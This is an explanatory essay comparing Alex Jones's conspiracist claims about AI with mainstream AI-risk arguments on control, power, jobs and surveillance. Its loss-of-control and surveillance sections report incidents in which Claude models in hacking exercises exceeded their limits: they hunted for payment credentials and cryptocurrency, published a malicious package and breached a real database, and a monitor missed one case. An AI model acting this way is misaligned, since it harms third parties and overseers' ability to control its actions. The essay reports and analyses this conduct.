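# Alex Jones on AI, and where conspiracist and mainstream warnings overlap

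## What Alex Jones has said about AI

Alex Jones is an American radio and internet broadcaster known for conspiracy theories. A conspiracy theory explains events by a secret, coordinated and harmful plan, and its believers usually hold to it despite evidence against it. Jones says a hidden elite uses artificial intelligence (AI) to control people and, eventually, to replace them. Researchers and critics who believe in no such plan also warn that people could lose control of AI, that it could put too much power in a few hands, and that it will take jobs and make mass surveillance cheap. Some of these warnings resemble Jones's, but how closely depends on which of his statements are compared, because he has been less consistent than his reputation suggests.

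Jones started his website, Infowars, from home in the mid-1990s after an Austin radio station fired him. The domain name cost him $9 (ABC News, *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win*, 2026). He claimed that the US government had carried out, or failed to stop, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and his audience grew as his claims got wilder. At its peak, by its own count, Infowars had 10 million visitors a month and more than $50 million a year in revenue (Collins, *The Onion debuts new parody of Alex Jones' Infowars*, 2026). After a gunman killed 20 first graders and six adults at Sandy Hook, a Connecticut elementary school, in 2012, Jones said that "crisis actors" had staged the shooting to win more gun control. His followers harassed the victims' relatives and sent them death threats. The relatives sued, and the case led to the breakup of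 Infowars. Jones later conceded under oath that the shooting had happened. He owes $1.25 billion under a Connecticut judgment and about $6 million under a Texas one, which an appeals court cut from nearly $50 million in August 2026. The families have not collected any of the money.

Jones filed for bankruptcy in 2022. At the end of April 2026 he was leaving the Infowars studio and planning to rebuild under new ownership, according to KPBS's *The Onion's bid to take over Infowars* (2026). He now broadcasts *Alex Jones Live* on the Alex Jones Network and still sells supplements and clothing. The satirical publication The Onion wants to license the Infowars brand and turn the show into a parody of itself. Appeals court orders have stopped the deal, and the Texas Supreme Court has refused the Sandy Hook families' request to dissolve those orders, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy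 Hook Families' Infowars Appeal*. The deal was still blocked in September 2026, and by then The Onion had put its parody on its own website instead.

Jones relies on a few terms when he talks about AI. "Globalists" is his name for the elite that he says is building a world government. Critics note that antisemites use the same word for Jews. The group is loosely defined. In a July 2024 broadcast, transcribed in Media Matters' *Alex Jones attacks “globalists” after Trump shooting* (2024), he gave the same warning to globalists, senators and "Silicon Valley people". Media Matters is a liberal group that monitors conservative media, and much of the public record of Jones's remarks comes from its clips. Transhumanism is the view that technology should extend human life and abilities beyond their present limits. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody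 can predict what follows. The online magazine Salon traces current discussion of it to a 1993 paper by the mathematician Vernor Vinge, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2030.

### The plot before AI

Jones added AI to a theory he had already worked out. His film *Endgame* (2007) is about a global elite that, according to Netflix's synopsis, will kill 80 percent of humanity and enslave the rest once its world government is secure. The film's entry in the database Critic, Sir! adds a motive by linking the killing to technology that lets the elite live forever. Neither synopsis mentions AI.

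In September 2013, the United States was considering strikes on Syria over its chemical weapons, and a proposal to put those weapons under international control had just appeared. *Alex Jones Links Syrian Weapons Proposal To Human Extinction Plot* (Powell, 2013) reports that Jones told his radio audience weapons inspections were a pretext for stripping countries of their industry. He said ordinary people would go back to the Stone Age while President Obama and the globalists kept aircraft and life extension for themselves. Most people would then die out, he said, and "humans merged with machines" would replace them.

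"A few thousand people are in on the whole deal," Jones said in a broadcast that probably dates from 2016, quoted in The Week's *Alex Jones shares some interesting thoughts on Donald Trump, aliens, and Satan*. He said they manipulate Americans through an "algorithm of tyranny" that can predict the future, and that behind them is an "alien force", which he also called the devil. In the same clip he demanded life extension for himself, along with space travel and "inter-dimensional travel". So he objects that transhumanists mean to keep life extension to themselves, not simply that they want to live longer.

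### Statements on AI from 2017 to 2026

On 6 September 2017, Jones said on his show that "the computer is already warring humans against each other," in a passage reproduced in Salon's *Alex Jones, Mike Cernovich warn of dangers of brain-eating robots* (2017). He said it was doing this through "the race narrative, the culture narrative" and the arrival of "Islamicists" as an extra provocation. He did not say in that passage who had built or ran the computer. His guest, the right-wing commentator Mike Cernovich, predicted tiny "quantum A.I. bots" that would enter people's brains unnoticed. These are the brain bots in the headline, and they are often wrongly credited to Jones. Jones replied that soldiers already had something of the kind. He said that for about 20 years troops had received an "anti-stress vaccine" that was really a nanotech virus and ate parts of the brain. He offered no evidence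 for either claim in the exchange.

By 2023 Jones was again focusing on human plotters. On 16 May he co-hosted *War Room*, the programme of Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, who later campaigned for limits on AI. According to the transcript in Media Matters' *Alex Jones says Elon Musk “more and more is joining our team”* (2023), Jones described closed meetings on life extension, held in big cities a couple of times a year. He named the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, as voices of the movement, and the actor William Shatner and the podcaster Joe Rogan as attendees. He conceded that most of those who attended were "not bad people" and went because they wanted to live forever. He paraphrased the message promoted at the meetings as "we're going to have this arms race and not worry about it", since the wealthy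 would basically live forever.

This is the closest Jones comes to an argument that can be examined step by step. He claims that wealthy people expect AI to give them very long lives, so they accept a reckless race to build it while everyone else carries the risk. The argument requires only that rich people have an odd belief and a strong incentive, but Jones adds a secret plan involving the closed meetings and the "globalist future". He also exempts Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI, because he says Musk has seen how dystopian that future is. Building AI is therefore not enough to make someone a globalist in Jones's account.

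Jones's statements from 2026 are shorter and angrier. Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* collects them from three editions of *Alex Jones Live*, all from the first weeks after he left the Infowars studio. In the episodes of 13 and 17 May he called data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, "the new system to rape us" and said that AI is "being deployed to make us obsolete". He complained that there was "not enough hype of how dangerous this is". On 1 June he said of AI that "the globalists are deploying it to replace us". He then brought up data centres' noise and water use, the harm to young people who use AI, and the lack of any "prohibitions", "controls" or "studies".

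The planning elite is probably the constant in Jones's account, since it appears in the 2007 film and in most of what followed. In his 2026 remarks, AI does nothing by itself, and globalists deploy it to replace human beings. The 2017 computer, which acts with aims of its own, is probably a variation, much like the alien force he described in 2016. Those two sets of remarks alone look like a reversal, but the 2013 broadcast already had the elite in charge and producing the machines, so the dates don't fit a steady shift from rogue computer to elite instrument. This reading rests on a handful of clips that outlets picked for being striking, and Jones may well have described AI both ways in the same month.

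The harms he lists have changed more clearly. He earlier warned of brain-eating vaccines and a machine behind racial conflict, which are hard to connect to anything an outsider could observe. His later complaints about lost work, noisy data centers, scarce water and lonely teenagers can be checked, and plenty of people make them without mentioning globalists.

### Surveillance, researchers and rules

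The quotations about AI surveillance that circulate under the name of Jones's programme are mostly other people's. *President mass surveillance* (VanDowe and Van Bloem) quotes a warning from *The Alex Jones Show* of 30 March 2026 about Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments. Harrison Smith, the host that day, worried about a "tyrannical technology" that a later administration might inherit. His guest Joe Kent, a former Trump official, agreed and said he felt that way about AI in general. *We’re headed to a surveillance state* (Dowe and Van Bloem) quotes Smith on another Infowars programme in June 2025, calling Palantir "the backbone infrastructure of the Mark of the Beast". Neither compilation quotes Jones himself. His own closest remark is the old one about an algorithm that predicts the future.

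Jones's complaint about regulation on 1 June 2026 implies that he wants limits on AI, but he didn't say which. It was too sweeping as a description of the time. Denver's city council had approved a one-year moratorium on new data centres in May, and the day after Jones spoke, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to new models for cybersecurity checks. The same Media Matters compilation includes both events. Jones was partly right about federal policy, because a request to companies is a weak control. He undercut his line about "studies" by going straight on to "the numbers", which he said already showed young people losing IQ and becoming depressed, since those numbers would have to come from studies.

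No reliable quotation from Jones has surfaced about AI safety researchers, who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, or about an international treaty to limit AI. He has been on the air for three decades, so this is weak evidence that he has no view. When discussing Syria in 2013, he treated international control of a dangerous weapon as a step in the globalist plan, which gives some hint that he would see an AI treaty as part of the threat.

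### From an army conference to "breaking news"

Some of Jones's claims start from real material. Tuquero (2023), in *No, CNN did not break news about a Pentagon ‘plan’*, traced one of them for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The claim concerns nanotechnology rather than AI, but it has the same theme as the vaccine story of 2017.

The material came from a 2017 conference in the US Army's "Mad Scientist" series, which brings in academics and companies to discuss future warfare. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command and a Georgetown University centre sponsored it. James Giordano, a neurologist who heads Georgetown's neuroethics programme, lectured on attacks that could affect the brain in battle. He mentioned drugs and nanoparticles as possible weapons, and also raised ethical objections. The conference report called for the United States to explore "not only what is possible,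 but what is justified".

Six years later, Jones played clips of the lecture on his 5 September 2023 show. The next day, a Facebook post carried 25 minutes of the show, with a warning that the Pentagon would force injections on people to make them sick. The caption claimed that the Pentagon planned to implant Americans with nanotech particles, and labelled this CNN breaking news. Tuquero searched news archives, the Defense Department's website and its press releases, and found no such plan or CNN report. PolitiFact rated the claim false.

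The Army did sponsor the lecture, and Giordano did talk about nanoparticles. But the claim turned a weapon that somebody might one day use on a battlefield into a plan to use it on American civilians, and presented a six-year-old talk as that morning's news. It also left out the lecture's ethical warnings. Tuquero attributes the claim to Jones but does not establish who wrote the caption, so someone else may have added the CNN label. A listener who looked up the lecture would have found a professor at an Army event saying some of the same alarming words, and could easily have taken that as confirmation.

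### The water claim

On 1 June 2026, Jones said of data centres, "They're stealing almost all the water." He gave no place, quantity or source. For the United States as a whole, the claim is false by a wide margin. Irrigation, power station cooling and public supply make up the great majority of American water use, and data centres use little compared with any of them. The claim could be less absurd for a single dry town next to a very large data centre, but supporting it would require that town's figures.

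His opponents in conservative media were not much more careful. Peter St. Onge, an economist at the Heritage Foundation, claimed that "AI uses almost no water", which doesn't address the concerns of people who share a local supply with a data centre. The commentator Ben Shapiro told his audience to look at almonds. He at least compared AI with another water user, as one must to judge national water use, though Media Matters quotes no figures from him either.

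### A critic from the same side

Joe Allen, a conservative critic of transhumanism who wrote *Dark Aeon* on the subject, shares many of Jones's dislikes. But during the debate in Congress over a moratorium on state AI laws, he told Salon that Jones was on the fringe of the right, among people who take the idea of the singularity "entirely too seriously".

The criticism applies more to some of Jones's claims than others. It doesn't undermine the argument he made on Bannon's programme, because wealthy people can act recklessly on a belief in the singularity whether or not the belief is true. It does undermine his 2013 claim about a new species, which depends on the technology doing what its most excited promoters predict. On that point Jones trusts the forecasts of the people he attacks more than many of their other critics do. Allen placed the "normie-con", who doesn't know or care about the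 technology, at the opposite end of the right, and a large number of traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims with "enormous apprehension" about AI between the two.

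## Four shared fears and where the arguments part

Jones shares four fears about AI with critics who reject conspiracy theories: loss of control, concentrated power, job loss and surveillance. People can fear the same outcome for incompatible reasons, so it helps to ask, for each fear, who causes the harm, whether anyone must intend it, what evidence would count against the claim, and what remedy follows if it is true. The table gives rough mainstream answers.

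| Fear | Cause of the harm | Must anyone intend it? | Evidence against it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | AI systems with aims their developers did not mean to give them | No | Capable models that reliably stop at a limit, even in situations no tester foresaw | Testing, monitoring, slower development |
| Concentrated power | Companies and officials who control the most capable AI | They intend to gain an advantage, though perhaps not the whole result | Many competing suppliers, and laws that bind the largest | Competition law, disclosure, checks on who commands AI |
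| Job loss | Employers cutting costs | No | Hiring that holds up in exposed jobs as AI use grows | Job creation, training, income support |
| Surveillance | Governments and companies that can now afford to read everything they hold | They intend to watch, though seldom to control everyone | Legal limits that hold in practice | Limits on collection and use, outside oversight |

Jones gives nearly the same answers for all four fears. He says globalists deliberately cause the harm, so any remedy has to start with defeating them. It's harder to find evidence against his claim than against mainstream warnings, because a secret plan could exist even if no one found a trace of it.

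### Loss of control

The mainstream argument starts from how developers build AI. They train a system by rewarding success at tasks rather than writing its aims by hand, and this strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, which may not be quite what they wanted. Money, passwords and computing power help with almost any goal, and a system can no longer pursue its original goal once someone switches it off or retrains it. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to acquire resources and avoid correction, whatever its goal. This requires neither malice nor a plot. As systems become more capable, companies give them more work with less supervision, and people may eventually be unable to stop one that goes wrong.

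Competition makes that last step more likely. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that every leading company underinvests in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Benton left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI risk.

Jones doesn't share this argument's premise that nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. In his 2026 remarks, the globalists deploy AI and it does what they want, so he assumes somebody has already solved the problem that worries safety researchers. If those researchers are right, the globalists would lose control along with everyone else. The warring computer in his 2017 broadcast is closer to the mainstream argument because it acts by itself, but that argument doesn't require the AI to be hostile.

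Real incidents now illustrate part of the theory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The company had asked the models to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for the number, it tried credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials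 leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

Mythos 5 looked for money only because it needed a phone number to continue its task. This is small-scale resource-seeking without malice. The incidents provide much less evidence about resistance to correction. No human intervened during the runs, some of the models tried to stop the task, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to evade oversight.

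Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It then re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the record, altering the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. That drop is modest evidence against the fear, and a rate near zero in unfamiliar conditions would be much stronger evidence. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test may not predict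 what they would do on real systems.

The faulty connection can't be the whole explanation, because Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

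None of this settles how dangerous present models are. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weaknesses in its own case, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may notice more often that they are being tested. METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.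 Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it was published without redactions.

The mainstream claim is testable in principle, but the tests are poor. The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that training may have taught the models only to score well on them. A sceptic can reasonably complain that safety researchers can't yet say which result would reassure them. Jones's claim is even harder to test, because no laboratory result bears on whether a hidden elite exists.

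### Concentration of power

Jones and the mainstream are closest here, because powerful people do have intentions, some of them about power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, sets out the economic side. AI improved as companies added data and computing power, which favoured the handful of firms that already had both. Under Presidents Biden and Trump, the US government used investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation to push American firms ahead. The promise of artificial general intelligence, AI that can work across most fields as people do, keeps investors paying for more computing power. If anyone did build it, those firms would gain even more power.

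The companies want profit and the officials want national advantage, and both say so, so this account doesn't require a secret plan. One critic compiled a long list of Anthropic's interests. The list, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes an in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals and the end of the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. It also includes a draft bill, shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied publicly, calling some items ordinary business, defending others and conceding mistakes. He wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

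The draft bill became public through a leak, so "openly documented" doesn't mean that companies volunteer everything. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it did this to keep confidential information from other AI developers. Outsiders can't check that reason, even though the subject matters to them. But METR was free to disclose the redactions and give its broad conclusions, including one that was awkward for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

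One mainstream argument also involves a plot to seize power. Anyone who wants to take over a state has needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, police and clerks, and any of them could refuse. AI able to do their jobs would remove that check, so a very small group could take power and hold it. The group would surely plan in secret, so mainstream critics can accept that conspiracies happen. They dispute Jones's claim to know that a particular group already exists and has been following one plan for decades. The mainstream argument is conditional and covers any group, including a company's executives or an elected government. It also gives auditors things to inspect, such as who can give an AI system orders and whether one person can change its instructions alone.

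The strongest evidence against a common plan is probably the race between AI companies. If one elite ran the industry, it could agree to build more slowly, accept less risk and share the proceeds. Instead, the companies hide research from each other and, as Benton describes, skimp on safety for fear of losing. They also disagree over policy. Anthropic, for example, supports export controls, while Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. If Jones replied that the rivalry is staged, no behaviour by the companies could count against his theory.

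### Job loss

Jones says that AI is "being deployed to make us obsolete", which makes replacement the purpose, whereas the mainstream account treats it as a by-product. An employer finds that software can do part of a junior worker's job for less and doesn't fill the next vacancy. When thousands of employers do the same, a generation struggles to find a first job, although nobody wanted that outcome. Companies do intend to replace particular workers, and AI firms hope to sell them the means, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. But that was a public forecast, and employers can want lower wage bills without wanting humanity to be obsolete.

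If employers are cutting costs, we would expect them to replace people where AI does the work cheaply and keep people where it makes them more productive. An elite bent on replacement would have less reason to stop there. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found that, in American payroll records up to September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates tasks rather than assisting people with them. This pattern fits cost-cutting well. It doesn't disprove a hidden purpose, but cost-cutting can explain it without one.

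A November 2026 report gives a larger figure with a weaker link to AI. It came from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, helped to start. They found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (between 4% and 5%) fewer than growth from 2005 to 2019 would have predicted. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the 1.5 million shortfall to people employers never hired, not to layoffs.

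Measuring a shortfall against a trend assumes the trend would have continued, and it doesn't identify a cause. The researchers point to higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy hiring during the pandemic. They also found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely moved in the economy as a whole. This is better evidence about AI, though those industries may also have over-hired in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this problem by controlling for shocks to individual firms and checking that their result held when they excluded technology companies.

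*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds a similar pattern among new graduates. Employment was initially five percentage points lower for those from the college majors most exposed to AI, and earnings were 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Together, the studies make it likely that some young people are already losing out on jobs because of AI, but they fall far short of showing that it has replaced workers in general.

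Which remedy makes sense depends on the cause. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. That could work if employers are cutting jobs to save money, but it would be naive to expect the people in charge to fund the plan if they want workers gone.

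### Surveillance

Governments and companies have long been able to collect more records than anyone could read. The mainstream fear is that AI can go through all of them. An agency with millions of messages or hours of video no longer has to choose which suspects deserve an officer's time. This can happen without anyone seeking total control, as long as someone wants to watch, which officials and advertisers plainly do.

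Anthropic's investigation of its hacking incidents shows how little human labor it now takes to read text in bulk, although the company was searching records of its models' work and not spying on the public. It first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. One person reading a transcript a minute, full time, would need more than 75 years to read those. With suitable changes, the same method would presumably work on emails or phone calls.

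The search also shows how such systems fail. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some of the runs with internet access, including one with an incident. When Anthropic tested a newer kind of monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor did not flag the case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the real targets as simulated. These errors are only partly reassuring, since a police force can do great harm with a system that often flags the wrong people.

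The record therefore supports the claim that AI can search enormous archives quickly, but with mistakes. For total control, somebody would also have to hold nearly all the records, combine them, interpret them correctly and use what they learned to make people obey. Jones assumes all of this when he speaks of an "algorithm of tyranny". Harrison Smith's worry about what a later administration might inherit doesn't depend on any of these conditions, and a civil liberties lawyer could have said much the same.

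### Remedies that look like the plot

The conflict over remedies is sharpest for loss of control. National testing rules could require companies to let outsiders examine their models and to publish more of the evidence. Jones has complained that AI lacks "controls" and "studies", so he might support such rules. But a country that slows its own companies can't be sure that others will do the same, so many people who fear loss of control want agreements between states. Anthropic supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Verification across borders would probably involve inspectors visiting data centres and tracking chips in other countries. Someone who believes that an elite is building a world government would see Anthropic's position as a powerful AI company asking for one.

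Public opinion suggests that the split is mostly over who should hold authority. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between paired hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents favored safety proposals by 12 percentage points. The preference for international rules was about a quarter as large and far less uniform. Respondents in five countries shared it, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

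Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether their countries should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Those who agreed more strongly also had a stronger preference for international AI rules. Left-right ideology had no such effect. The researchers did not measure belief in conspiracy theories, so they can't distinguish people who value national self-government from people who suspect a plot. Well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals cared somewhat less about safety than everyone else, but were no keener on international rules. That is mild evidence against the idea that the well-off in general want authority moved above the nation, although Jones's "few thousand people" are a much smaller and richer group.

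An AI treaty could partly answer the ordinary objection about sovereignty. States could inspect each other, as they have under arms control agreements, and keep the right to withdraw, without creating a permanent world authority. These terms would probably not satisfy Jones, who saw even weapons inspections for Syria as a pretext.

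## How journalists and researchers explain conspiracist fears of AI

Jones's theory fits poorly with the evidence on corporate rivalry, hiring and AI accidents, so its appeal needs another explanation. Some writers focus on the people who believe such theories. Others focus on the AI companies, whose own talk of extinction can sound stranger than anything their critics say about them. A few of the writers who criticize the companies have themselves been accused of being conspiracists.

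### Wrong facts, real grievances

The Canadian journalist Naomi Klein begins *Doppelganger* (2023) by describing how people kept mistaking her for Naomi Wolf, a feminist writer who had become an ally of Steve Bannon. Wolf told right-wing outlets that the global elite was using the Covid pandemic to introduce mass surveillance. According to the New Statesman, Klein thought this sounded like a garbled version of her own book *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), which is about how governments and companies exploit disasters.

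Klein argues that conspiracy theorists "get the facts wrong but often get the feelings right", the line that heads Haslam's review, *In Doppelganger, Naomi Klein says the world is broken* (2023). People have good reason to be angry about concentrated wealth, and drug companies did make a lot of money from the pandemic. When the left stops talking about a subject like that, somebody else takes it up and offers someone to blame. Ryan Grim, who interviewed Klein for The Intercept (2023), listed opposition to mass surveillance among the principles the left had abandoned. If Klein is right, debunking alone won't win people back, because the grievance remains. In an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, *How the Mirror World Distorts Our Reality*, she gave the Canadian campaign for publicly funded prescription drugs as an example of what might win them back.

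Klein's formula fits Jones's 2026 remarks about noise, water and lost jobs quite well, but not his earlier claims. It's hard to say what correct feeling lay behind his claims about a brain-eating vaccine or about the Sandy Hook families, who had done nobody any harm. The formula is also too easy to apply after the fact, because almost any theory about powerful people will resemble some real complaint about them. And the dangers of AI were already getting attention by May 2026, when Denver halted new data centres and Jones complained of too little "hype".

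Klein's account probably explains Jones's listeners better than it explains Jones. He sells supplements to his audience, which gives him a reason to take up whatever frightens people, whether or not the fear has any basis. Klein allows for this kind of salesmanship. According to the Australian Book Review, she describes Wolf and Bannon as skilled at spotting issues that the mainstream ignores. I think grievances draw listeners to Jones's AI stories and income explains much of why he tells them, though outsiders can't tell how much of them he believes.

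*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) fits Klein's formula less well. It reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories, each about a theory they held, using evidence tailored to them. Belief fell by about 20% and was still down two months later, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. The experiment did not address participants' grievances, so facts evidently matter more than Klein's formula suggests, at least when they respond to a believer's own reasons. But most of the belief survived, and people who think AI is the elite's weapon might be less willing to listen to a chatbot.

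Psychologists also measure conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to believe in hidden plots. In a 2024 study of 298 people, Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues found that those more prone to conspiracy beliefs viewed AI more negatively. The sample was small, and a correlation can't show which attitude came first. Still, the finding raises the possibility that some of Jones's listeners would distrust AI regardless of its effect on their jobs or water supply, and Klein's account barely covers them.

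### Is belief in AGI a conspiracy theory?

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review), Heaven (2025) argues that the AI industry's own belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI) has much in common with a conspiracy theory. When AGI fails to arrive, believers can change the predicted date or what the term means. They think they have grasped a truth that most people miss, and they expect AGI to bring a kind of salvation. Heaven also thinks the belief is harmful because it draws money and talent away from more tangible problems and encourages people to wait for a machine to solve the hard ones.

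The comparison to a conspiracy theory breaks down because a conspiracy theory needs secret plotters, and AI companies openly say they want to build AGI, often while asking investors to fund it. "Prophecy" would be a more accurate word for what Heaven describes, because a prophecy can be wrong, self-serving and hard to disprove without anyone conspiring.

The charge of magical thinking also looks weaker now. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People who forecast something like this ten years earlier were more accurate than people who dismissed it. Heaven's argument about flexibility is stronger. There is no agreed test for AGI, so one person can call a system AGI while another looks at the same system and says AGI is decades off, and neither has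 to admit a mistake.

Heaven's article may also help explain Jones, though not in the way its title suggests. AI companies say publicly that they hope to build machines that can do nearly everything people do. Someone who believes the companies mean this, but distrusts them, already accepts most of Jones's theory except its claims about globalists.

### Who gains from talk of doom

When people who build AI warn that it could kill everyone, many listeners suspect a sales pitch. The economist Daron Acemoglu made a version of this argument in Salon in June 2025. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, made it much more fully that December in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema. O'Sullivan says that by warning of catastrophe, the companies cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment,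 little regulation and a few people making the decisions. Meanwhile, the public hears less about warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their every movement, or about the people, mostly in poorer countries, who view images of abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them out.

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk joined calls to slow AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called this "a suspicious time" for such warnings, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She also attacked Palantir, which Harrison Smith had warned about on Jones's programme.

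These arguments mix three claims that need different evidence: that AI companies gain from talk of doom, that their leaders don't believe what they say, and that they planned the talk as a diversion. Lennard mostly keeps to the question of gain, and says her point holds whatever the executives believe. O'Sullivan also makes a claim about intent, calling the shift of attention "neither accidental nor benign", but his evidence is nearly all about who profits. Klein distinguished profit from intent more carefully in a passage of *The Shock Doctrine* quoted by the Sydney Review of Books, where she wrote of corruption and exploitation that "the truth is at once less sinister and more dangerous".

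O'Sullivan's own history of the idea is evidence against the warnings having been planned as a diversion. The mathematician Irving John Good wrote about self-improving machines in the 1960s. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other enthusiasts worked out the theory of uncontrollable AI in the following decades, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed. Companies didn't invent these warnings to divert attention, though they may well have found them useful later. O'Sullivan also grants that the theorists clarified real questions about control.

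It is also less certain than it seems that AI companies gain from these warnings. Lennard concedes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. For years the heads of the biggest technology firms, including Meta and Nvidia, mostly played down the risk of extinction, which would be odd if talking about it were good for business. And some readers take the warnings as a reason to restrain the companies. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* likewise treats catastrophic risk as a reason to ask why private companies have so much power.

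Critics can ask who gains from any position on AI. When Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs, he said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention, and Meta had an obvious interest in avoiding rules about future models. From the right, The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* applied the question to people who warn about AI, after the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Jacob Coxon went on Fox News in September 2026 to argue for slower development. The question is worth asking because the answer can be a reason to distrust a speaker, but it can't show that what the speaker says is false.

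### Does doom talk distract?

The claim about distraction is easier to test than the claim about motives. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Different groups read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

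The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase is less certain. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

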